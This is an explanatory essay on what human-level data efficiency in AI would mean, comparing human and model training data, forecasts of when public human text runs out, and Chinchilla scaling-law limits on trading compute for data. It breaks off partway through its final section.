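# What human-level data efficiency in AI would imply for data limits and forecasts

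## What human-level data efficiency means and how large the gap is

Data efficiency, often called sample efficiency in the technical literature, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. An AI system with human-level data efficiency would need about as much data as a person to reach comparable competence. The gap is the ratio between the data an AI system needs and the data a person needs. Today's large language models train on tens of trillions of words, while a person reaches adult competence on a few hundred million at most. The size of the gap depends a good deal on what counts as data, and researchers disagree about that.

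### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi (2026). Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, but the average depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits up the text. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, gives a training set of about 12.5 trillion tokens. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers in the report's comparison. Two companies' token counts for the same text can therefore differ by a fifth.

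Pre-training is the first and largest stage. Given a passage of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, so a model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. An optimisation routine shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats on more text. Researchers judge the result by the loss on text the model has not seen. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, states in the model card for DeepSeek V4 that it pre-trained both versions on more than 32 trillion tokens.

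Shorter stages follow. In fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers measure the amount of calculation used in all of this, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

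Compute and data are separate inputs to training. A developer can use more compute on the same text by making the model larger or by running several passes over the data. Much of the argument about data efficiency is about how much that extra compute improves the model.

### Learning from scratch and learning one more skill

Data efficiency can refer to learning from scratch or to learning one more skill. An infant acquiring its first language learns from scratch, as does a network whose parameters still hold random values. An accountant picking up a new piece of software is learning one more skill, as is a trained language model when a company wants it to use that software. A learner that is good at one of these is not necessarily good at the other, and arguments about the gap often shift between the two.

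Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, focuses largely on how much data a model needs to learn each additional skill. AI companies buy expert data, meaning demonstrations, grading rules and practice tasks that paid specialists make to teach a model a particular skill. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of these specialists, and points to job listings at the data suppliers Mercor and Surge, which include work for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files. Counting tasks understates the gap between models and people, because a student may do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a common RL method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. The figure of hundreds of experts is Patel's own reading of the market, but an industry earning billions of dollars a year from this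 work would be hard to explain if models could learn new skills from little data.

Models can also learn in context, which means learning a task from material in their input without any change to their parameters. Samuel Knoche points out in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) that a leading model will often master an unfamiliar notation from a single example, or use a programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once. This suggests that a trained model can already learn some things from about as little data as an educated person needs. But the model loses what it learned once the material leaves its input, whereas a person usually still remembers some of a new notation days later. Lasting changes still require training, which is the step that involves the hundreds of experts.

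### The size of the gap

The usual figures are for learning from scratch. Patel calculates that a person who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour takes in around 200 million tokens from birth to adulthood, and compares this with tens to hundreds of trillions for a frontier model. Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so the upper part of that range is an estimate. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists about 40 trillion pre-training tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which is 200,000 times Patel's figure for a person. Patel describes the gap as "close to a million fold", which would require a training set at the top of the range.

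The human side of the ratio is also uncertain. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates bounds from recordings of family life. A child in a talkative home hears about a million words a month, and one in a home with little talk hears perhaps a tenth of that. By age 20, the low rate gives about 30 million words, and the high rate plus two or three books a week gives 400 million. Converted to tokens and compared with 40 trillion, these bounds imply a gap of a factor of 75,000 to a million. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which describes child-scale training texts in 45 languages, uses a figure of under 100 million words from infancy to maturity, toward the lower end of Frank's range.

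Frank observes that a child who has heard a tenth as much language as the average person can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. So the 200 million tokens that an average person takes in are more than the minimum for general competence, possibly much more.

Dividing one number by the other does not account for the different abilities the two learners end up with. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens can answer questions on law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar that almost no single adult could answer, and some of its data went into that breadth. Frank raises the related concern that developers test models on complex reasoning tasks, while psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help. Frank still expects a gap under fairer tests, because adults pass most of the tests that developers set for models despite having encountered far less language.

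Gu argues in *More learning, less data* that because people learn from orders of magnitude less data than AI models, some learning algorithm, training objective or architecture must make this possible. The conclusion follows only if people really do learn from less data, which Knoche denies.

### Whether the senses count

The figure of 200,000 covers only language. A child hears the word "dog" while looking at a dog and probably touching it. Knoche argues that a child gets most of a word's meaning from this nonverbal experience and attaches the word afterwards as a label, while a model trained only on text has to reconstruct the meaning from the surrounding words.

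Knoche also tries to measure the stream, starting from a calculation that the AI researcher Yann LeCun presented in 2024 and lowering several of its inputs. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits per second, where LeCun had assumed 10 bytes. Because the two eyes see nearly the same scene, Knoche multiplies by 1.2 for the second eye, where LeCun had doubled. The result is about 12 million bits per second. Over the 200 million or so seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12, that comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or roughly 300 terabytes. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, stored at 16 bits per token, is about 80 terabytes. By this count, the child has received nearly four times as much data as a model trained on that text. If each token carries only about 4 bits of real information, as Knoche estimates,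 the child has received 15 times as much.

This would reverse the gap, and several writers reject it. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen calls the raw bitrate meaningless because so much of the input repeats itself; someone sitting in a room and staring at a screen receives almost the same picture for hours. The objection applies most strongly to the 15-fold figure, which removes the redundancy from the text but leaves much of it in the vision, as Knoche partly concedes. Patel estimates that the sensory input a person receives by adulthood is equivalent to tens to hundreds of billions of the kind of tokens that models use. The 40 trillion figure is still between a hundred and a few thousand times larger.

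There is no agreed way to convert a second of vision into an equivalent amount of text. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) cautions that training set sizes can be compared directly only within one domain, since a data point may be an image in one domain and a word in another. Models have also trained on images for some time. The training mix for the Llama 4 models, more than 30 trillion tokens by Meta's account, includes images and video, so a fair comparison would add visual data to both the human and the model totals.

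Comparing people who lack a sense with people who have it is a way to test how much sensory data matters to intelligence without converting that data into tokens. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI who replied to Knoche's essay, recalls that vision makes up more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain. He says that people blind from birth, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and are still fully intelligent. Neither writer cites measurements. Gwern makes the narrower claim that deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks, but that their fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, often remains normal.

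Even in its narrower form, the observation weakens any account that relies on terabytes of visual data. It is compatible with an account in which some experience of acting in a physical and social world is essential, but a modest amount through any of the senses is enough.

The language children hear is also unusual in kind, because adults simplify it and the child can answer back. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, tested part of this by training small language models on transcripts of what children in 20 English-speaking families heard at home. Pooling all the families' transcripts, about 2.8 million tokens, gave the best scores. One model trained on this pool chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 67 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50, but it scored only 50 percent on everyday knowledge of the world. Models trained on dialogues written by GPT-4 improved faster on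 meaning and world knowledge as their data grew. As text, then, child-directed speech seems to have no special advantage for training. But this evidence is weak, because the pooled transcripts amount to only two or three months of listening in a talkative home and leave out gestures and shared attention to things in the room.

### Evolution as earlier training

A common defence of AI systems is that people do not start from scratch either. Hundreds of millions of years of natural selection shaped the brain, so on this view a newborn resembles a pre-trained model.

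The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it holds less than a gigabyte, and only a fraction of that concerns the brain. A frontier model's parameters fill terabytes. Patel concludes that the genome is too small for evolution to have passed down anything like a trained network. Evolution may instead have produced good settings for the learning process and good internal goals, with the equivalent of parameter training still taking place within each lifetime. Knoche, who disagrees with Patel about most of the rest, accepts that "evolution" is not an explanation by itself, because whatever evolution contributed has to fit in the genome and do some specific job there.

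The genome argument rules out inheriting facts in bulk, but people could still inherit tendencies that help them learn from less data. An inborn tendency to divide a scene into separate objects, or to find novelty rewarding, might take very little genetic code and greatly reduce the experience a child needs. Frank lists this kind of early knowledge, of objects, agents and events, among the leading explanations for children's efficiency.

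Patel has another reply, which does not depend on genetics. If pre-training is how an AI system catches up with evolution, a pre-trained system should need little data to learn additional skills, as an educated adult does. The market for expert data suggests that it still needs a lot.

### What people bring to a new task

Prior knowledge, whether inherited or learned, can make a learner look efficient. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much of people's speed comes from such knowledge. They built a simple platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy, and they didn't tell players the goal. They then redrew the game several times, keeping its structure but hiding one kind of familiar cue in each version. A different group of 120 people played each version.

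The original game took players 1.8 minutes on average. They needed 4.3 minutes when plain coloured blocks replaced recognisable objects, and 6.1 minutes when the pictures were misleading, such as ice creams where the dangers were. Covering the platforms with decoy blocks, so that no object stood out, raised the time to 7.7 minutes. When the researchers hid all these object cues at once, the average rose to 20 minutes. Players died 40 times, compared with about three in the original, and wandered almost at random. The researchers had to raise the pay because so many players gave up.

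Most of these changes had little effect on an RL agent playing a smaller game of the same type, because it had no expectations for them to violate. It slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, and then by nearly half. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to an assumption about visual similarity built into its type of network.

The result supports Knoche's view that the most startling comparisons set an experienced human against a blank network, but a large gap remains. In a first, simpler experiment, people finished a small game in about 3,000 actions, while the agent needed about 4 million, some 1,300 times as many. After the researchers disguised the graphics, people took 6,500 actions and the agent again took about 4 million, still about 600 times as many. If the elevenfold slowdown from the larger game carried over to the small one, the agent would still need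 more than 100 times as many actions as people, though this estimate is rough because it combines results from two different games. The players also still knew which way things fall and what arrow keys do, and game-playing algorithms have improved since 2018, so the remaining gap doesn't by itself show how much better the human learning rule is, if it is better at all.

Gwern reads the wider evidence as showing that neural networks learn from small amounts of data roughly as well as people do when the comparison is like for like, which makes their need for so much pre-training data more puzzling to Gwern. Byrnes, however, argues that no existing general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even if, like a human learner, it first had the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience.

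### Quantity, quality and coverage

A gap measured in tokens ignores the differences between kinds of data. Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) separates three ways data can run short, a scheme he credits to Herbie Bradley. Data quantity means more data of a kind already held, such as further encyclopedia articles or more coding exercises of the same difficulty. Data quality means data that shows the same skills done better, such as expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems, or the same collection with the poor material filtered out. Data coverage means data on knowledge and skills not yet represented at all. For example, a company may have thousands of finished financial models in spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one.

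Better data efficiency helps with quantity, quality and coverage to different degrees. It relieves a shortage of quantity almost by definition. It should also make quality less pressing, since people can learn from messy examples. For coverage, it reduces the number of examples a learner needs, possibly to a handful, but someone still has to supply them. For many jobs, the relevant records are kept inside firms or were never made.

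Four consequences of closing the gap are in dispute. If a few hundred million tokens were enough to train a capable system, the finite stock of human writing might stop limiting training. Compute might become more valuable relative to data, or less valuable overall if efficient learners needed little compute to train. Systems might learn a job after deployment from the few weeks of experience that a new employee gets, whereas developers now have to assemble expert data beforehand. Forecasts of when AI will match human researchers, and of how fast it will advance afterwards, would need to state whether they assume the gap closes, and how.

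## Projections of when human text runs out

The best-known projection of when AI training will use up human writing comes from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much public text people have written and how fast training sets were growing, then calculated when training sets would be as large as the supply of text. The heavily revised 2024 version gives 2028 as the median year and 2026 to 2032 as the likely range.

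### Counting the text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text is on the web from the size of Google's search index. They searched for words whose frequency they already knew and calculated the size from the number of results. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages, which was their central estimate (95 percent interval: 100 billion to 1.2 trillion). The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that underlies most open training sets, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Together, these central values give about 440 trillion tokens. After simulating the uncertainty in each input, the researchers got a median of 510 trillion, with an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

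A second method estimates the total amount of human text from how much people upload. User statistics from the large platforms suggest that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Scaling that by the number of internet users in each earlier year gives a total of 3,100 trillion tokens. This figure includes pages behind logins, so the paper treats it as an upper bound.

Villalobos and colleagues adjusted the raw stock for quality and repetition to estimate how much text is usable. Based on filtering experiments, they believe developers can use 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. A model still learns something from a second or third pass over the data, so they counted repetition as increasing the stock at most fivefold. As a rough reconstruction, a fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text, and tripling that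 for repetition gives 300 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, gives the same figure for the "effective stock", with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

The projected date depends heavily on what counts as good text. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), the original forecast, projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. It put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it again. Together, these changes increased the estimated stock more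 than tenfold in two years, although the amount of text people had written grew only a little.

Some sources still give smaller figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and describes training sets as approaching that limit. Several developers have disclosed training sets three times as large, so the figure must be out of date or use a narrow definition of quality. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) gives an intermediate estimate of perhaps 40 to 90 trillion tokens of English.

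### From stock to dates

The stock of human text grows slowly. Google's index had stayed about the same size for a decade, possibly because old links stop working about as fast as new pages appear, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated growth of 0 to 10 percent a year. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, put the rate at about 7 percent in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast*.

Training sets grew much faster, by a factor of 2.4 per year across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 (interval roughly 1.9 to 3.0). The largest sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens.

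Villalobos and colleagues gave equal weight in their forecast to this trend and a projection based on compute. For a fixed amount of compute, a developer gets the lowest loss with about 20 tokens per parameter, and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The best number of tokens is therefore D = √(20C/6), where C is the compute in FLOP, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much text. In the combined forecast, training sets reach the size of the stock of human text in 2028, in a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

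Many developers use more text than this rule prescribes, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. The stock would last until 2027 if they used five times as many tokens per parameter, and would have lasted only until 2025 if they used 100 times as many. Meta used about ten times as many for Llama 3 70B.

Additional text does little to change these dates. Closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, by the paper's estimate. Using all of it would delay the dates by about a year and a half, and would raise obvious privacy and legal problems. Paying people to write would not help much either. Ten million people typing full time would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

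### How the forecast has held up

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, estimates that there are between 100 and 1,000 trillion tokens of public human text and that frontier training sets grow 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a single training run could use all of this text before 2030. Epoch AI also reports that training sets for language models in general have grown faster, at 3.7-fold a year since 2010.

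Publicly disclosed training set sizes followed the trend for a while. Epoch AI's table lists 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 a year later, a 2.4-fold increase. (The table also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for a smaller model OpenAI released the same day, so the larger figure is probably an error.) Disclosed sizes have hardly changed since then. DeepSeek V4 used a little over 32 trillion tokens, whereas growth of 2.7-fold a year from Qwen3 would have reached about 170 trillion by late 2026. The trend may have broken, or it may be continuing at companies that don't disclose their figures. Disclosed totals can also include images and machine-written text, so they only imperfectly measure how much human writing a model has used.

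The compute half of the forecast is easier to check. Grok 4's training run, the largest known to Epoch AI, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the square-root rule, a run of that size should use about 41 trillion tokens. Using up the stock of human text would take 100 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a run that large would come just under three years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, in the middle of 2028.

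Machines now write much of the new text, which the forecast did not account for. *Model Collapse* (The AI Downside, 2026) cites an August 2026 Pew finding that over a third of the pages put online since ChatGPT's release look at least partly machine-written. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the active web is already synthetic. Some human sources are also shrinking. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow, but within two years of ChatGPT's release they were posting fewer than 50,000, according to *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (爱范儿, 2026). Common Crawl still adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), but many of those are repeat visits. When Villalobos and colleagues looked, its 250 billion pages came from only 75 billion distinct addresses.

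The growth rate of the stock of human text doesn't change the projected dates much. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if the stock grew by 20 percent a year instead of 10 for ten years, the extra text would make up for only about one year's growth in training sets. If the stock stopped growing altogether, the effect would be similarly small. Machine-written pages are a bigger problem for quality, since developers have to find the human text among them.

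The most quoted claim about running out of data came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who told the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024 that AI had hit "peak data". He argued that compute keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet", and so pre-training in its present form would end. CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* has a transcript of the passage.

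Sutskever's claim about supply was roughly right, since the stock of human text grows far more slowly than compute. But developers had not yet used all of it. The largest disclosed training sets then held about 18 trillion tokens, and Alibaba doubled that within months. Sutskever gave no date for the end of pre-training, and companies still pre-train models. Epoch AI's 2025 report found little public evidence that scaling had stopped working, and the first models known to have used more compute than GPT-4 scored about as well as expected from the trend. Davidson writes in an essay for Forethought that the shortage of good internet text did slow progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as RL kept the overall pace up. This is close to what Sutskever expected, as he predicted a turn to systems that reason in the same talk, which McKay covers in *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current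 AI Training Methods*. In 2026, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, describe pre-training as only now entering a period in which compute grows faster than good data.

An exhaustion date is therefore the year in which developers would run out of public human text if they used no other data and kept enlarging their training sets at the old rate. They have good reasons to slow that growth or use other data before then, and the projection cannot show how much capability they would lose by doing so.

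### The same calculation for a more efficient learner

Suppose the largest training set today has D tokens, the usable stock is S, and training sets grow g-fold a year. The stock then runs out after ln(S/D)/ln(g) years. If a new method gets the same result from 1/m of the text, the starting point drops from D to D/m, which delays exhaustion by ln(m)/ln(g) years. This table gives the delay for the three growth rates above.

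| Growth of training sets per year | 10-fold gain in data efficiency | 1,000-fold gain | 100,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 2.6 years | 7.9 years | 13.2 years |
| 2.7-fold | 2.3 years | 7.0 years | 11.6 years |
| 3.7-fold | 1.8 years | 5.3 years | 8.8 years |

At the current frontier rate of 2.7, a tenfold gain is worth a little over two years. The uncertainty about the stock, from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, is worth exactly as much. A 100,000-fold gain, which would close most or all of the gap on the usual figures, moves the median date from 2028 to about 2040. (Letting the stock grow by 5 percent a year adds about another half year.)

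Twelve years seems a small gain from such an enormous improvement because the formula assumes that developers would use the new method to train on 2.7 times as much text every year until they had used all of it. By then, matching their results with today's methods would take 30 quintillion tokens. The formula does not account for whether developers would want to continue that far or could afford the compute.

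If data efficiency improves e-fold every year, rather than just once, the amount of text needed grows only g/e-fold a year, where g is the yearly growth factor for training sets. If e is as large as g, the text never runs out. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better techniques cut the compute needed for a given performance about 2.5-fold a year, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 6. Some of that reduction comes from better use of data, but nobody knows how much. If all of it did, it would have cancelled out the 2.4-fold yearly growth in training sets.

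### Reaching human competence and going beyond it

The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens is 1.5 million times the 200 million that Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood. That stock is a generous count because it includes an allowance for repetition, which researchers measured on today's models and which may not hold for a very different learner. The roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens are 500,000 times Patel's estimate. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives a higher figure for human experience, about 350 million words by college age, which would reduce that multiple to around 200,000.

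On any of these counts, a learner as efficient as a person would have far more text than it needed to reach human competence, though it might also need other kinds of experience. This would matter most for languages with little text online. Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If the same share applies to usable text, there are about 1.3 trillion distinct tokens of Chinese, which is a small fraction of a current training set but more than 6,000 human lifetimes' worth.

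Human-level data efficiency would remove the data limit on reaching human competence. AI developers want to go further, and whether data would limit them then depends on how much an efficient learner gains from each additional lifetime of reading.

A model with human-level data efficiency might keep improving with more text at the same rate as today's models, but from a much better starting point. Developers would then have every reason to train it on all available text, and the limit would return in about 2040, as in the table. Or the model might learn most of what text can teach from a small part of the stock, with the rest mostly repeating what it had already learned. More text would then no longer help, so the size of the stock would stop mattering and further progress would have to come from something else.

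People are the only known learners this efficient, and none of them has read enough to show how much such a learner would gain from reading all the distinct text. Someone who read for eight hours every day for 60 years, at 250 words a minute, would get through about 2.6 billion words, roughly one part in 30,000 of that text. It seems safe to expect a learner that read everything to have broader knowledge than any person, since a lawyer and a chemist have read different things and a learner that had read both would know both subjects. It is much less clear that reading everything would make a system a better chemist than the best chemists, who have read only a tiny part of the whole.

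### What nobody has written down

In Davidson's terms, a token count measures quantity but not coverage, because a skill that appears in no document doesn't change the total.

Developers' purchases suggest that they are already looking for particular kinds of text. AI companies have been ordering old books in lots of a thousand to a million copies, according to *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a report from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体. A million different books of 100,000 words each would come to about 130 billion tokens, less than half a percent of Qwen3's training set. The extra text alone would hardly be worth the trouble, but the purchases make more sense if the books are better written than the web or cover things the web leaves out.

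Some of the knowledge missing from public text has been written down but not made public. 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes public text as heavy on everyday life and entertainment and short of specialist knowledge in medicine, industry, law and precision manufacturing. In one of the report's examples, the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and the data company Snorkel AI used 3,200 real patient records, labelled by experts, to build a system for identifying cancer patients who might join clinical trials. A more efficient learner might have needed only thirty records, but they would still have had to come from a hospital.

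Other knowledge has never been recorded. Educating Silicon estimates that all human communication, most of it speech, comes to about 150 trillion tokens a day, so people produce the equivalent of the entire effective stock every two days and keep almost none of it. Most of that is small talk, but it also includes what a foreman tells a new hire. People often don't put physical skills into words even when they talk. 姚 reports that Mecka AI, a company that sells training data for humanoid robots, recruits ordinary people to wear motion sensors and film themselves making coffee or repairing equipment. For research, Davidson notes that there is plenty of code to learn from but much less data showing good judgement about what to investigate.

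A good enough learner could work out some of what nobody has written down. In mathematics, for example, it could derive a great deal by reasoning from existing text. But reasoning about published text can't establish how one factory's pump behaves when it overheats, or whether a new compound is toxic. Someone has to observe the pump or test the compound. Villalobos and colleagues similarly argue that, in the longer term, AI systems will probably have to learn from interacting with the world, for example through experiments, to surpass human knowledge of it.

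Better data efficiency would make these gaps much easier to fill. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in a given job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience, or several careers' worth for a system that learned as quickly as a person. This would not work for knowledge specific to one role, which Davidson expects AI to learn as an apprentice does, by shadowing the one person who does the job.

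## What scaling laws say about trading compute for data

A developer that runs short of text can still buy more compute and train a larger model, which usually needs less data to reach the same loss. Growth in model size may therefore narrow the gap with human data efficiency, but only up to a limit. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, suggest that if a model starts with the best balance of parameters and data, adding parameters can cut the data it needs by a factor of roughly ten at most.

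### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. The parameter term, A/N^α, is the loss added by the model's limited size. The data term, B/D^β, is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β determine how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow. If β is 0.28, for example, doubling the data cuts the data term by 18 percent.

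The formula is named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their results. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute on far less text.

The published Chinchilla constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data on 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts, then refitted the formula. The original fitting routine had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse.

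| Constants | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Corrected (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

The original constants imply that the best use of Chinchilla's compute would have been about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla used and the one Hoffmann and colleagues got from two other methods. The estimate of B is still imprecise, with a standard error of about 1,300.

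With the corrected constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla. The constant term E accounts for 1.82 of this, and the parameter and data terms account for about 0.08 each. Adding parameters and data without limit could therefore reduce the loss by only about 0.16.

### How much data unlimited parameters can save

Compute is proportional to N × D, so a developer can raise N by 1 percent and lower D by 1 percent without changing the amount of compute. The parameter term then falls by about α percent and the data term rises by about β percent. At the best split, called the compute-optimal point, these changes cancel out:

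α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term. That ratio is 0.82 with the original constants and 1.05 with the corrected ones.

Now suppose the developer wants the same loss from less data. The data term grows, so the parameter term has to shrink by the same amount, and it can't go below zero. Even with infinitely many parameters, the data term can grow only to 1 + β/α times its starting size. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the developer can cut the data by at most this factor:

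(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is about 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones.

Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast uses the original constants and gives the limit as a "factor of ~10". Patel is responding to a common suggestion that the brain learns from little data because it has many more synapses than models have parameters, and that making models ten or a hundred times larger might therefore close the gap. If people are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than models, a factor of ten is far too small to close it.

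Infinite parameters are also the extreme case. This table shows what smaller savings would cost a developer starting from the compute-optimal point.

| Cut in data | Parameters needed (original constants) | Compute needed (original) | Parameters needed (corrected constants) | Compute needed (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.4 times | 1.2 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 3-fold | 5.4 times | 1.8 times | 6.2 times | 2.1 times |
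| 5-fold | 32 times | 6 times | 62 times | 12 times |
| 7-fold | 500 times | 72 times | 240,000 times | 35,000 times |

Halving the data raises total compute by only a fifth or a quarter, because the larger model that makes up for the missing data trains on half as many tokens. A fivefold cut takes much more compute, though a developer very short of text might conceivably accept it. Somewhere beyond that, the compute required becomes unreasonable.

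The obvious worry about this calculation is that nobody has trained anything like an infinitely large model, and the formula is least accurate in that direction. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, compared the formula with two large sets of training runs. Its errors reached several percent where parameters and data were most out of balance. Adding the two terms together assumes that the benefit of more parameters doesn't depend on how much data there is, and the measurements contradicted this. The researchers got a better fit by raising the sum to a power k:

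L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The extra exponent does not change how parameters and data trade off against each other at a given loss, so the formula for the largest possible saving stays the same, and only the fitted values of α and β differ. The values fitted to the two full sets of runs imply maximum savings of about 7.7-fold and 2.7-fold. The exponents that Qin and colleagues fitted to their own runs imply 8.5-fold.

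Patel writes that different constants would not change the nature of the result, and the algebra supports this. For a model at the compute-optimal point, the saving in data is less than e^(1/α), whatever the value of β. If α is 0.34, this limit is 19-fold. Closing the gap between Llama 4 Scout and a person would take a 200,000-fold saving, which would require an α below about 0.08, but α is 0.28 or higher in all the fits above.

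### Models with more room to save

Adding parameters can save more data when a model starts with too few for its dataset, because its parameter term is then larger relative to its data term and extra parameters can remove more of the loss. If the parameter term is p times the data term, unlimited parameters can reduce the data needed to reach the same loss by at most a factor of (1 + p)^(1/β).

Many current models are in this position, because developers often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter to make a model that is cheap to run. Llama 3 70B used 214 tokens per parameter, according to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*.

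With the corrected constants, the parameter term in Llama 3 70B's predicted loss is about 2.6 times the data term. An infinitely large model could therefore, in principle, reach the same loss on about 460 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, a 33-fold saving. The first 4.6-fold of that saving would also reduce training compute. A compute-optimal model with 190 billion parameters would match Llama 3 70B's predicted loss with only 3.3 trillion tokens and about 40 percent less training compute, but it would need more compute to run. The remaining 7.1-fold is the most data that any compute-optimal model could save by adding parameters while keeping the same loss.

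GPT-3 had the opposite imbalance, with 175 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Even with unlimited parameters, it would have needed more than a third of that data to perform as well.

The calculation is less clear for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters (the "active" ones) for each token. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 in models with downloadable weights, and recent ones have about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Kimi K2 trained on 484 tokens per active parameter but only 15.5 per parameter in total. The corrected formula gives a maximum saving of about 58-fold if N counts only the active parameters, and 7-fold if it counts them all. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models that use every parameter for every token, so we can't tell from it which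 count to use.

Even the larger figure leaves most of the gap open. Unlimited parameters could reduce the data needed 200,000-fold only if the original model had trained on more than 100,000 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, which no developer has come near.

### What compute is worth when data is capped

If a developer has already used all the text it can get, D is fixed and further compute can only go into a larger model. As N grows, the parameter term disappears and the loss approaches a floor:

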